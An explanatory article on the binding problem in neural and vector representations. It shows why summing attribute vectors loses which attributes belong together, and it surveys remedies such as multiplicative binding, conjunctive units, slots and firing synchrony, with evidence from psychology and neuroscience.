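# The binding problem in distributed vector representations: why vector addition loses structure and how binding operations recover it

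## Vectors, sums and the question of what belongs together

The binding problem is the problem of how a system that represents several things at once keeps track of which properties belong to which thing. It arises in neuroscience, psychology and the study of artificial neural networks. The usual illustration is a pair of pictures, one showing a red square and a blue circle, the other a red circle and a blue square. Both contain red, blue, a square and a circle, so the list of attributes (individual properties, such as red or square) is the same for both. The pictures differ only in their objects, meaning the combinations of attributes. A representation that distinguishes the pictures must therefore record which colour goes with which shape.

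On paper, it is trivial to show which features belong together by writing "red square" on one line and "blue circle" on the next. This is harder for neural networks because of how they hold information. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, review the evidence that many networks represent their input as a sum of vectors, one for each feature. These sums work very well for some tasks, but the way they work also causes the binding problem.

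### Local and distributed codes

A neural network consists of many simple units, each with a numerical activity at any given moment. These activities, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, so a layer with 1,000 units produces vectors with 1,000 entries.

The simplest way to use the units is to give each thing its own, with one unit for red, another for square, and so on. This is a local code. In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Geoffrey Hinton says that local codes are easy to understand, to set up by hand and to learn, but that they handle things with parts badly. If one unit stands for a big yellow Volkswagen, for example, we have to explain whether someone set it aside in advance or the network creates it on the spot, and how it relates to the units for big, yellow and Volkswagen.

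Hinton defines a distributed code as a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons. Each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. A single unit's activity therefore means little by itself, which makes the code harder to read, but there are good reasons to accept this.

One advantage of distributed patterns is capacity. Twenty on-off units can represent only twenty things in a local code, but they have over a million possible patterns. Another is tolerance of damage. If one unit in a local code is destroyed, the network loses an item outright, whereas a pattern of 1,000 equally strong entries still points in nearly the same direction after losing 100 of them (the cosine, defined below, between the old and damaged patterns is about 0.95). Perhaps most usefully, related things can have overlapping patterns, so what a network learns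 about one carries over to the other. Hinton points out that this overlap also makes it hard to attach very different responses to similar items.

He illustrates the savings with a scheme called coarse coding. One way to register the position of a point on a surface is to cover the surface with small cells, one unit per cell. Coarse coding instead uses three overlapping arrays of cells three times as wide. Each array needs a ninth as many units, so the three together need a third as many as the small cells did, and the three large cells that contain the point still determine its position. In $k$ dimensions, using $r$ arrays of cells $r$ times as wide reduces the number of units by a factor of $r^{k-1}$. However, the scheme loses resolution, because two points close together activate overlapping sets of units and the code may no longer separate them. It locates one point very efficiently but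 has more difficulty with two, and the same pattern recurs with colours and shapes.

### The inner product and near-orthogonality

To compare two vectors $x$ and $y$, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

$$\langle x, y\rangle = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + \dots + x_ny_n$$

This number is the inner product. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The inner product, or the cosine when lengths vary, measures similarity.

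A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually orthogonal vectors. But near-orthogonality usually suffices, and choosing vectors at random is enough to get it.

To see why, fill two vectors of $n$ entries by flipping a coin for each entry, +1 or −1. Each product $x_iy_i$ is then also +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product adds $n$ independent products of this kind. Its mean is 0, its variance is $n$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}$. Each vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, so turning the inner product into a cosine means dividing by $n$, and the standard deviation of the cosine is

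$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The cosine similarity between two random vectors with 10 entries typically has a magnitude of about 0.32, so accidental resemblances are common. With 1,000 entries the typical magnitude is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle within two degrees of a right angle. With 10,000 entries it is 0.01.

For storing a large vocabulary, the tails of the distribution matter more than its width. At $n$ = 1,000, a cosine beyond ±0.2 is more than six standard deviations out, and the probability that two random vectors have one is about one in four billion. Ten thousand random vectors form about fifty million pairs, so the chance that at least one pair has a cosine beyond ±0.2 is around 1 percent, even though there are ten times as many vectors as dimensions.

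### Testing whether an item is in a sum

Near-orthogonality makes it possible to add vectors together and still find out afterwards what went in. Give each attribute a random vector, scaled to length 1, and represent the first picture by adding four of them, entry by entry:

$$x = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

The sum $x$ has 1,000 entries, the same number as each of the vectors added to make it. The test for red is the inner product of $x$ with $v_{\text{red}}$, which is the sum of four terms. The first is $\langle v_{\text{red}}, v_{\text{red}}\rangle$, which is exactly 1. The other three are the inner products of red with square, blue and circle. Each is a small random number with a standard deviation of 0.03, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.055, so the test returns roughly 1. A test for green, which is not in the picture,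 returns the sum of four such random numbers, which is roughly 0 with a standard deviation of 0.063. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore separates the two cases by a wide margin.

The small random numbers are crosstalk, the noise that the other items in a sum add when one item is read out. Crosstalk grows with the square root of the number of items. With 100 vectors in the sum, its standard deviation reaches 0.32, and about one absent item in eighteen would pass the test by accident. The vectors can also be weighted, as in the general form that Wattenberg and Viégas give. If the sum contains $a_i$ times the vector $v_i$, its inner product with $v_i$ is close to $a_i$.

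This arithmetic assumes random vectors. Training need not make a network's vectors for red and orange orthogonal, and when patterns overlap by design, crosstalk is larger and no longer random. The test still works if the overlaps are modest and few features are present at a time.

The test only detects presence, however. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector. The sum is the same whether the duck is on the capybara or the capybara is on the duck, because addition ignores order. They connect this weakness with Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on neural networks. For the coloured shapes, tests can confirm that red and square are present, but no further test on $x$ can reveal whether the square was the red one.

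### Where the problem comes from

The name "binding problem" comes from neuroscience. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), trace a simple form of the problem in neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and its discussion in neuroscience to Peter Milner in 1974 and Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), von der Malsburg described it as a defect in the standard account, on which what the brain represents at a given moment depends on which cells are active. A set of active cells has "no way to express relations between active cells", such as the fact that two of them stand for parts of the same object. His proposed solution used the fine timing of the cells' signals.

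Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, note that some cells in the primate visual cortex respond to an object's orientation whatever its colour, while others respond to colour whatever the shape. If every cell covered only a tiny patch of the visual field, shared position could settle which colour went with which shape. But cells further along the object-recognition pathway respond to increasingly large regions, eventually the whole centre of the visual field. Several objects then fall within one cell's region, and the number of possible wrong pairings rises steeply with the number of objects.

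In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published experiments in which this failure occurred in people with normal sight. They briefly showed participants a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end. Participants had to report the digits first, which kept them from attending to each letter in turn, and then any letters they had seen, along with the colour of each. Treisman's later *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* gives the display time as about 200 milliseconds. It reports that on about a third of trials people combined a colour and a letter that were both in the display but did not belong together, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions.

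Some of the errors in that third of trials could be misperceptions, or guesses that happened to match a colour elsewhere in the display. Another of the 1982 tasks, which Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes from the then unpublished work, helps separate these errors from mispairing. Participants looked for a target, say a red N, among three coloured letters. Some displays had no red N but did have a green N and a red X, so that swapping colours would produce the target. Others had a green N and no red at all, so that only misperceiving a colour would produce it. People wrongly reported the target on 35 percent of displays of the first kind and 22 percent of the second. (When the target was present, they found it 68 percent of the time.) Mispairing explains the 13-point difference, which is a real effect but considerably smaller than a third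 of trials.

Treisman took the errors as evidence that the visual system first registers features separately and joins them only when a person attends to a location. An earlier experiment fits this well. In *A Feature Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) asked people to identify a target and say where it was. When a single feature such as an orange colour marked the target, people who got its position badly wrong still identified it correctly 68 percent of the time in one version and 75 percent in another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When only a combination of colour and shape marked it, people who made such position errors did no better than guessing. So it seems possible to detect that orange is present without detecting where, which is roughly the information a membership test on a sum provides. The resemblance is loose and does not show that the brain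 adds vectors.

Other researchers have contested the role of attention ever since. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that the 1982 conditions with and without a load on attention also differed in exposure time, uncertainty about position and how soon people reported. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, failed to get the effect in several of their first experiments. They attribute many published cases to crowding, the interference between closely spaced shapes away from the centre of gaze. They did find illusory conjunctions between widely spaced letters when they strictly copied an earlier design. Those errors became less frequent but did not disappear when people reported the letter before the digits, so fading memory cannot fully explain them.

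Reynolds and Desimone also report that R.M., a patient with damage to both parietal lobes, which are thought to help direct attention, often mismatched two letters and their colours even after looking at them for up to ten seconds, so brief exposure cannot explain his errors. Whatever the right theory of attention turns out to be, such errors show that a person can have correct information about which attributes are present without correct information about how they are paired.

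### Encoding, and the words for it

"Binding problem" can also refer to the question of how activity spread across the brain gives rise to a single, unified conscious experience. Greff and colleagues mention this meaning but set it aside. The much narrower question about vectors is whether the pairing of colours with shapes can be recovered from a given representation. A table with one row per object and columns for colour and shape lets a reader recover every pairing, but it doesn't explain conscious experience. An explanation of why experience feels unified might also leave open how any particular code stores "red square".

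Researchers discuss the narrower question in terms of roles and fillers, which apply to sentences as well as scenes. A role is a place in a structure, and a filler is what occupies it. In "George loves Peace", one of Hinton's examples, the roles are agent, action and object, and the fillers are George, loves and Peace. Swapping the agent and object fillers changes the sentence's meaning but keeps the same words, as with the duck and the capybara.

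Binding means recording that two items belong together, such as a particular role and its filler. A binding operator takes two vectors and returns a representation specific to that pair. Unbinding uses one member of a bound pair as a key to recover the other, exactly or with some noise. With square as the key, unbinding should return red for the first picture and blue for the second.

To separate the two pictures, the role must specify an object, as "colour of the square" does, or the operator must bind red directly to square. Binding red to the role "colour" would not separate them, since both pictures contain red and blue.

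## Why a sum cannot say which attribute belongs to which object

Adding all the attribute vectors at once loses the pairing. Adding them in two steps loses it too, because a sum is the same however its terms are grouped. If we add red to square to make one object vector, add blue to circle to make another, and then add the two object vectors, we get the same total as adding all four attribute vectors at once.

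### The regrouping argument

Plate (1995) addressed the storage of structured information in fixed-length vectors in *Holographic Reduced Representations*. He suggested representing an object's features as long random vectors and adding them, but warned that the "ownership" of features could become confused. For example, a red circle plus a blue triangle has the same sum as a red triangle plus a blue circle.

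Short vectors make this easy to check. Take

$$\text{red} = (2,0,1),\quad \text{blue} = (0,1,3),\quad \text{square} = (1,1,0),\quad \text{circle} = (0,2,1)$$

Then the red square is (3, 1, 1) and the blue circle is (0, 3, 4), which add up to (3, 4, 5). The red circle is (2, 2, 2) and the blue square is (1, 2, 3), which also add up to (3, 4, 5). All four object vectors are different, so the pairing of color and shape is lost only when the object vectors are added together.

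For the general case, suppose a scene has $k$ objects, and object $i$ has colour $c_i$ and shape $s_i$. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(v_{c_i} + v_{s_i}\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{c_i} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{s_i} = \sum_a n_a v_a$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times attribute $a$ occurs in the scene. The index $i$ was the only thing linking a colour to its shape, and it is absent from the right-hand side. So any two scenes with the same attribute counts get the same vector.

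The argument holds however the code represents each attribute. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, encountered the problem while studying monkeys that chose between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. They let the neural response to a gamble's value be any function of that value, however nonlinear, and did the same for its position. As long as the response to both gambles is the sum of these separate parts, swapping the values leaves it unchanged, so a monkey relying on this code would have no basis for choosing the better side.

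Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) call the resulting false candidates "ghost" memories in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. If the attribute vectors are high-dimensional, random and of length 1, the template for a red square, red + square, has an inner product of about 2 with the scene vector. The template red + circle also scores about 2, though the scene contains no red circle. Green + square scores only about 1, so the sum does rule out objects with an attribute missing from the scene. Crosstalk will make the scores for red square and red circle differ slightly, but this difference can't show which one is present, because the other picture produces exactly the same two scores.

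### How many bits go missing

If all $k$ objects have different colours and different shapes, the first colour can go with any of $k$ shapes, the second with any of the remaining $k-1$, and so on. This gives $k!$ possible pairings, all of which produce the same sum. Two objects have 2 pairings, six have 720 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Identifying one of 720 equally likely pairings takes $\log_2 720 \approx 9.5$ bits, and the sum provides none of those bits. A third attribute, such as size, multiplies the number of arrangements by $k!$ again, so six objects have 518,400 arrangements, and identifying one takes about 19 bits.

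Johnston and Freedman (2023), in *Redundant representations are required to disambiguate simultaneously presented complex stimuli*, get the same count for a related problem, in which one brain region has a list of animal sounds, another has a list of animals, and something must match them up. If the lists share no information, any matching of $N$ animals is wrong with probability $1 - 1/N!$. For six animals that is 719 times out of 720. (A random matching still gets one animal right on average, whatever $N$ is, so a test that gives partial credit will make guessing look somewhat better than this.)

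Repeated attributes reduce the number of scenes that match a given sum. A scene with a red square, a red circle and a blue circle contains two reds, one blue, one square and two circles. The only other scene with these counts is a blue square and two red circles, so there are two candidates, compared with $3! = 6$ when three objects all differ in colour and shape. If all the objects have the same colour, there is no ambiguity.

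*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers all these cases. It uses a feature code $F$, which lists the features present in a scene, and an object code $O$, which lists the objects. $F can be worked out from $O$, but $O$ usually can't be worked out from $F$. The conditional entropy $H(O \mid F)$ is the number of bits still missing about the objects once the features are known. With $k$ distinct colours, $k$ distinct shapes and equally likely pairings, it equals $\log_2 k!$, and it is smaller when some pairings are more likely than others. The same quantities can be estimated for trained networks, and Huang and colleagues found that the summary vectors of image encoders hold less than half of the binding information in a scene.

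### Ambiguity, crosstalk and two meanings of superposition

Adding dimensions, choosing better vectors or using a stronger decoder does not solve the problem. The regrouping equation holds separately for each entry of the vector, so 10,000 entries are no better than three. It also holds for any attribute vectors, whether random, orthogonal or learned. A decoder is a function of the vector, so however it is trained, it gives the same output for both pictures encoded as (3, 4, 5). If that output is "red square and blue circle", it is right about one picture and wrong about the other.

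Crosstalk is a different problem, and adding dimensions reduces it. Crosstalk causes errors when noise makes the different vectors of two scenes hard to tell apart. Adding dimensions does not resolve the pairing ambiguity, because both scenes have the same vector.

The pairing ambiguity and crosstalk are easy to confuse because both are associated with the word "superposition", which in its plain sense means a sum. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) uses "superposition catastrophe", a term it traces to von der Malsburg, for the loss of information about how objects are arranged, which is the pairing ambiguity. Researchers who try to interpret trained networks use "superposition" differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.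 Some feature directions must then overlap, which causes crosstalk. The remedies that fail for the pairing ambiguity work well against crosstalk.

In an extreme case, two features share a single dimension, with one pushing the value up and the other pushing it down. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes mistakes only when both are active. Shi and colleagues report that as the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder of this kind recovers almost all of their variance, while every linear decoder misses at least half. For one linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. Decoders that search for a sparse solution can work with a width roughly proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

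Crosstalk and the loss of pairing can each occur without the other. If each of the four attributes has its own unit, so that red is (1, 0, 0, 0), square is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on, there are as many dimensions as features and no crosstalk, yet both pictures come out as (1, 1, 1, 1). Conversely, Hersche and colleagues gave each of 6,600 possible objects its own vector of 512 entries. There is crosstalk because there are far more objects than dimensions. But they made each object's vector by multiplying its attribute vectors together instead of adding them, so a red square's vector is nearly orthogonal to a red circle's, and sums of whole objects keep the pairing.

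### Adding a tag to each item

An obvious repair is to label the attributes that belong together. Choose a tag vector $t_1$ for one object and $t_2$ for the other. Add $t_1$ to red and to square, add $t_2$ to blue and to circle, and pool everything:

$$(v_{\text{red}} + t_1) + (v_{\text{square}} + t_1) + (v_{\text{blue}} + t_2) + (v_{\text{circle}} + t_2)$$
$$= v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}} + 2t_1 + 2t_2$$

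For the other picture, we add $t_1$ to red and circle and $t_2$ to blue and square. The total is the same again. With $t_1 = (4,0,1)$ and $t_2 = (0,3,2)$, both pictures sum to (11, 10, 11). An added tag is just another attribute, so the regrouping argument already covers it. We can tell from the total that each tag was used twice, but not which attributes it was added to.

Plate's paper uses tags of this type, adding a random identity vector to distinguish individuals of the same kind. The person Mark is being + person + id<sub>Mark</sub>, which works for representing Mark alone. But adding the vector for a dog called Rex, being + dog + id<sub>Rex</sub>, gives the same total as if Mark were the dog and Rex the person.

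A sum also loses which role each object plays in a sentence or scene. Adding a vector for "on" would not distinguish Wattenberg and Viégas's example of a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck, because both scenes contain "on". Adding role vectors for "upper" and "lower" doesn't help either, because duck + upper + capybara + lower equals capybara + upper + duck + lower.

Word order is probably the most familiar case. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) notes that averaging fixed word vectors gives "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" the same representation. *Encoding word order in complex embeddings* (2019) describes the usual way to give language models information about order, which is to add a position vector to each word's vector. If these sums were pooled immediately, the two sentences would still get the same representation, since both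 contain the same words and positions 1, 2 and 3. Adding position vectors can work because the models keep a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and let the tokens interact before any pooling.

In Johnston and Freedman's example, suppose hearing lists a bark on the left and a meow on the right, while vision lists a dog on the left and a cat on the right. Matching the two lists by position assigns the bark to the dog. Errors occur mainly when the animals are close together and noise reverses their apparent order in only one list. This method relies on each list having a separate entry for each animal that includes its position. Pooling the entries leaves no separate entries to match.

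### An interaction before the sum

Since adding anything to the attributes separately is futile, what red contributes to the total must depend on whether it goes with square or with circle. Johnston and colleagues make this precise by adding a term to the object code:

$$f(c,s) = u(c) + v(s) + w(c,s)$$

Here $u$ depends only on the colour, $v$ depends only on the shape, and $w$ depends on the combination. Subtract one picture's total from the other's, and every $u$ and $v$ cancels. What remains is

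$$\Delta = w(\text{red},\text{square}) + w(\text{blue},\text{circle}) - w(\text{red},\text{circle}) - w(\text{blue},\text{square})$$

A decoder can distinguish the pictures only if $\Delta$ is not zero, and in a noisy system $\Delta$ must be large compared with the noise. Making $w$ depend on both attributes isn't enough, because if $w$ is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, those parts still cancel and $\Delta$ is zero.

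Multiplication doesn't split in this way. If we multiply the example vectors entry by entry, red and square give (2, 0, 0) and blue and circle give (0, 2, 3), for a total of (2, 2, 3). Red and circle give (0, 0, 1) and blue and square give (0, 1, 0), for a total of (0, 1, 1).

Squaring can supply the interaction without an explicit product, if it is applied to each object's vector before the objects are added. Squaring the entries of each object's vector and then adding gives (9, 10, 17) for the red square and blue circle, and (5, 8, 13) for the red circle and blue square. The results differ because $(a+b)^2$ contains the product $2ab$. Squaring the entries of each attribute vector at the start only produces different attribute vectors, whose sums are still the same for both pictures. Squaring the entries of the final total also fails, giving (9, 16, 25) for both. An ordinary nonlinear network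 could therefore avoid the ambiguity without a purpose-built binding operator, provided that it combines each object's attributes nonlinearly before it pools the objects.

Some evidence for such interactions in brains comes from Johnston and colleagues, who recorded 929 neurons in five reward-related regions of the monkey brain. A model with an interaction between value and side best fit the responses of 10 to 19 percent of neurons, depending on the region. In their theory, the rate of mispairing depends on the size of the interaction term relative to the noise, and strengthening the purely additive signals does not reduce it. But a larger interaction term makes the code for value differ more between left and right, so less of what is learned about value on one side transfers to the other.

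In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained artificial networks on synthetic scenes and tried to predict each scene's vector from the attributes in it. An additive formula could recover which attributes were present but not which objects. Adding products of attribute vectors to the formula made the objects recoverable, even for combinations it had not been fitted to.

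Vector symbolic architectures are systems of fixed-length vectors with fixed operations for summing and binding. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) describes them as binding attributes into objects and then summing the objects. Reading a scene back reverses these steps, first finding the objects in the sum and then the attributes of each object.

### When a sum is enough

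Many tasks don't require knowing which attribute belongs to which object. With only one object, red + square is unambiguous because both attributes must belong to it. Some systems avoid the ambiguity by handling objects one at a time. Hersche and colleagues describe image-reasoning systems in which one network picks out each object's region and a second then extracts the object's attributes, but this requires running two networks.

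Sums are also a good code for plain sets, where the question is only what is present. *Deep Sets* (2017) proposes networks that transform each element of a set with a function $\phi$, add the results, and apply another function $\rho$ to the total. According to the theorem behind this design, as *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) states it, any function on sets of elements from a countable collection can take the form

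$$\rho\left(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\right)$$

This may seem to contradict the regrouping argument, but the elements here can be whole objects. Let $\phi$ assign 1 to a red square, 2 to a blue circle, 4 to a red circle and 8 to a blue square. One picture totals 3 and the other 12, and every other set of these objects has its own total as well. So a single number keeps the pairing, while 10,000 dimensions cannot if $\phi$ acts on colour and shape separately. (It would be a terrible code in practice, since the slightest noise could turn one scene into another.)

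When each object is encoded as a whole and the resulting vectors are added, the number of dimensions limits what the sum can represent. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) shows that representing every continuous function of a set this way requires a vector with at least as many entries as the largest set has elements. Adding dimensions solves this problem, but not the problem of pairing attributes with objects.

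World knowledge can also fill in a pairing that the sum has lost. People can tell who chopped what from the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion" in any order, an example from *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022). To find out how common this is, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took subjects, verbs and objects from real sentences, removed the grammatical markings and shuffled the order. They asked 484 English and Russian speakers which noun was doing the action. People were right about 89 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Russian, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A neural network classifier had a median accuracy of 87 percent across 30 languages.

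If two nouns were equally likely to fill either role, the words alone would leave one bit of information missing. An accuracy of 89 percent means that at most about half a bit is missing on average. The experiments left out clauses with pronouns, which are very common and which Mahowald and colleagues expect to be even easier.

The remaining 10 to 15 percent of clauses matter disproportionately because they include most of what people do to each other, such as "Ray helped Lu", and anything surprising, such as an onion chopping a chef. A system that relies on the words alone will get the surprising cases wrong with high confidence. But it can still score well on ordinary text, which may be why, as Mahowald and colleagues suggest, scrambling the word order often lowers language models' scores on standard tests by only a few points. Arbitrary colours and shapes make a stricter test of binding,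 because a red square is no more likely than a red circle.

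## Dedicated units, separate slots and timing

Researchers have also kept track of pairings without multiplying attribute vectors or using any other binding operator. They have given each combination its own unit, given each object its own group of units, and made the units for one object fire at the same moment. The brain may well use some mixture of these methods.

### One unit per combination

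The most direct approach is to have one unit that responds only to red squares, another that responds only to blue circles, and so on. Researchers call these conjunctive units, because each responds to a conjunction of attributes. Eight colours and eight shapes require 64 units, which is manageable, but ten attributes with ten values each require $10^{10}$. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, consider 32 attributes with 16 values each. These would require $16^{32}$ units, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, whereas the human brain has fewer than $10^{11}$ neurons.

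Dedicated units also give up the benefit of overlapping patterns, so what a network learns about red squares doesn't carry over to red circles.

Brains use some conjunctive units. Roelfsema's *Solving the binding problem* (2023) notes that a neuron in the visual cortex might respond only to red vertical lines, and that neurons at higher levels respond to whole categories such as zebras. But a particular zebra in a particular pose is unlikely to have its own neuron.

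### Units that respond to several combinations

O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, reply that the explosion comes from giving each unit only one combination. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, with one unit for each, and every scene has two objects that differ in both colour and shape. The 18 possible scenes form nine pairs, and both scenes in a pair turn on the same units. Suppose a seventh unit turns on if the scene contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. It is on for a red circle with a green square, and off for a red square with a green circle. It also distinguishes the two scenes in each of the other eight pairs, because whichever two colours and two shapes appear, exactly one of the two pairings includes a combination on the unit's list.

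This example is a little too simple. With four colours and four shapes, a single on-off unit can't show which colour goes with which shape, whatever combinations it responds to, so a realistic network would need many partly redundant units of this kind.

How many? Cer and O'Reilly calculate a lower bound. To specify $N$ objects with $D$ attributes of $F$ values each takes

$$\log_2 \left(F^D\right)^N = N D \log_2 F$$

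on-off units. Four objects with 32 attributes of 16 values need only 512. But this is just a count of bits. The simplest code that achieves it gives each object its own 128 units, four per attribute, and contains no conjunctive units at all. So the bound shows that the number of possible scenes is no obstacle in principle, but not that a trained network would find an efficient conjunctive code.

O'Reilly and Busby trained a network whose input was a 4 × 4 grid of locations with eight feature units at each. Each object had two of the eight features, which allows 28 objects, and each display contained two objects, side by side or one above the other. They trained it on questions such as which object was at a given location, where a given object was, and where it was relative to the other. All of this information had to pass through a single layer of 200 hidden units.

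The 26 objects used in training allow 62,400 inputs. After training on about a quarter of these, the network was roughly 95 percent correct on familiar objects in new locations. After training on about a tenth, it was roughly 80 percent correct. On the two objects left out of training, the error rate stopped falling at about 15 percent, however much the network trained. In a related test by Cer and O'Reilly, a network had to rearrange three items on instruction. It trained on a third of the possible cases and made only 2 errors on 138 new ones.

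These are good results for small networks, but the grid task makes binding easier. The input has separate units for each location, so the features arrive already grouped into objects, and the network only has to preserve the grouping. The two new objects also combined familiar features, and the network had trained on the other 26 of the 28 possible pairs. Its error rate still stayed at 15 percent, so it is far from handling any new pairing immediately. O'Reilly and Busby think the brain also needs selective attention.

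Holyoak and Hummel (2000) object in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* that a conjunctive code has one pattern for John as the lover in "John loves Mary" and another for John as the beloved in "Mary loves John", and nothing marks the two patterns as the same John. Adding units would not solve this. The problem matters for reasoning because people can infer from "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves George" that John is jealous of George only if they recognize Mary as the same person in both roles.

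The objection is decisive against a network with only narrow conjunctive units. It has less force against O'Reilly and Busby's network. Many of its hidden units responded to mixtures of object, location and relation, but others responded to an object's features wherever they appeared, and these provide some of the missing overlap.

### A separate slot for each object

A slot is a group of units reserved for one object or position. If red and square go in one slot and blue and circle in another, the pairing is clear, because the network keeps the two vectors side by side and never adds them. Slots also need few units. With ten attributes that each have ten possible values, one slot needs 100 units, so four objects need 400.

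NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s to pronounce English text, had a separate slot for each letter position. Its input was seven letters at a time, each represented in its own pool of 29 units, and its output was the sound of the middle letter. "Cat" and "act" therefore activate different units. But a "c" in the third pool shares no units with a "c" in the fourth, so the network must learn about the letter separately in each position. The fixed number of pools also limits the input to seven letters.

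If every slot uses the same weights, the network doesn't have to learn the same thing separately for each slot, and it can compare objects because they share a format. However, Greff and colleagues point out that identical slots with identical input would all end up with the same content, so the network needs a way to assign objects to slots. It can assign them by location, as convolutional image networks do, but then an object that moves may change slots. It can assign them by category, as capsule networks do, but then two objects of the same category compete for one slot. A recurrent network can attend to one object per time step, which lets the number of slots vary, but later stages can't access all the objects at once without extra machinery.

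Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the slots compete for parts of the image:

1. An encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors.
2. Each slot starts as a random vector from one shared distribution, so the slots differ slightly from the start.
3. The network divides each feature vector among the slots according to similarity. The shares add up to 1, so the more one slot takes, the less remains for the others.
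4. Each slot's vector is updated using the weighted average of the features it received, and steps 3 and 4 repeat a few times.

The network trains by reconstructing the image from the slots, so it needs no object labels. Later versions reconstruct the features of a large pretrained image network instead of pixels, which works better on photographs. Since the slots share weights, users can change the number of slots after training, but they still have to choose that number. If there are too few slots, one may have to hold two objects, and the original ambiguity can return inside it.

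Huang and colleagues suggest that early slot attention models may be limited in the features they learn because their binding mechanism scales poorly, but they do not test this. The separate token vectors in transformers, the networks behind current language models, are a looser version of slots.

Slots that aren't tied to position or category also give the same scene many codes, because six objects can occupy six slots in 720 different orders. Whatever reads the slots has to treat all these orders as equivalent. This is the opposite of the problem with a sum, which gives many scenes the same vector.

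### Firing at the same moment

Timing can also bind attributes, without extra units or slots. The units for red and square fire together, then the units for blue and circle, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over a full cycle, the activity is the same as in the plain sum, but the timing shows which attributes belong together.

Holyoak and Hummel favour this approach because their objection does not apply to it. The same units represent John in every role, firing in synchrony with the "lover" units in one sentence and with the "beloved" units in another. A new pairing also needs no new units or training.

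Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, built a reasoning system this way. To represent "John gave Mary a book", the unit for Mary fires in step with the unit for the recipient role. The rule that recipients become owners is a connection from "recipient" to "owner", so the owner unit starts firing in step with the Mary unit too, and the system has inferred that Mary owns the book. Another connection lets it infer that she can sell it. Inference time depends on the number of steps, not on the number of rules stored.

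The number of distinct individuals is limited because each needs its own moment in the cycle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the limit at about seven or eight. For example, at 40 cycles per second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, which leaves room for eight objects if they must be about 3 milliseconds apart. The limit is less restrictive than it sounds because each individual can take part in many bindings. It also falls within the range of 3 to 9 objects that Greff and colleagues give for human working memory.

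Cer and O'Reilly raise three objections to binding by timing. The bindings vanish when the firing stops, so a lasting memory needs another kind of code, as Holyoak and Hummel accept. Small timing errors would mix up the objects. It is also unclear how other neurons would read the code. A neuron with equal connections to all four attributes gets the same total input for either pairing. A neuron that responds only when red and square fire together can distinguish the pairings, but it is a conjunctive unit, which timing was supposed to make unnecessary.

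Shared attributes are also awkward, since the red unit must fire at two different moments if there are two red objects. In artificial networks, standard training methods don't work with discrete spikes. Some researchers therefore replace each unit's activity with a complex number, whose size gives the strength of the feature and whose angle gives the group it belongs to.

### Whether the brain uses timing

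The early evidence came from cats. Roelfsema describes an experiment by Gray and colleagues in which neurons in the visual cortex fired in closer synchrony when responding to one long bar than to two short ones. The rhythm was in the gamma range, about 30 to 80 cycles per second.

Roelfsema argues that later findings rule out synchrony as the brain's method of binding. Gamma synchrony disappears within a few millimetres of cortex, while the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart. In a more direct test, monkeys used their attention to trace one of two curves. Neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronized than neurons responding to different curves, and in one monkey they did not synchronize at all. There is also evidence against the assumption that synchronized spikes have a stronger effect on other neurons. When Histed and Maunsell used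 light to activate neurons in the visual cortex of mice, the animals detected a 3-millisecond burst no better than the same number of spikes spread over 100 milliseconds.

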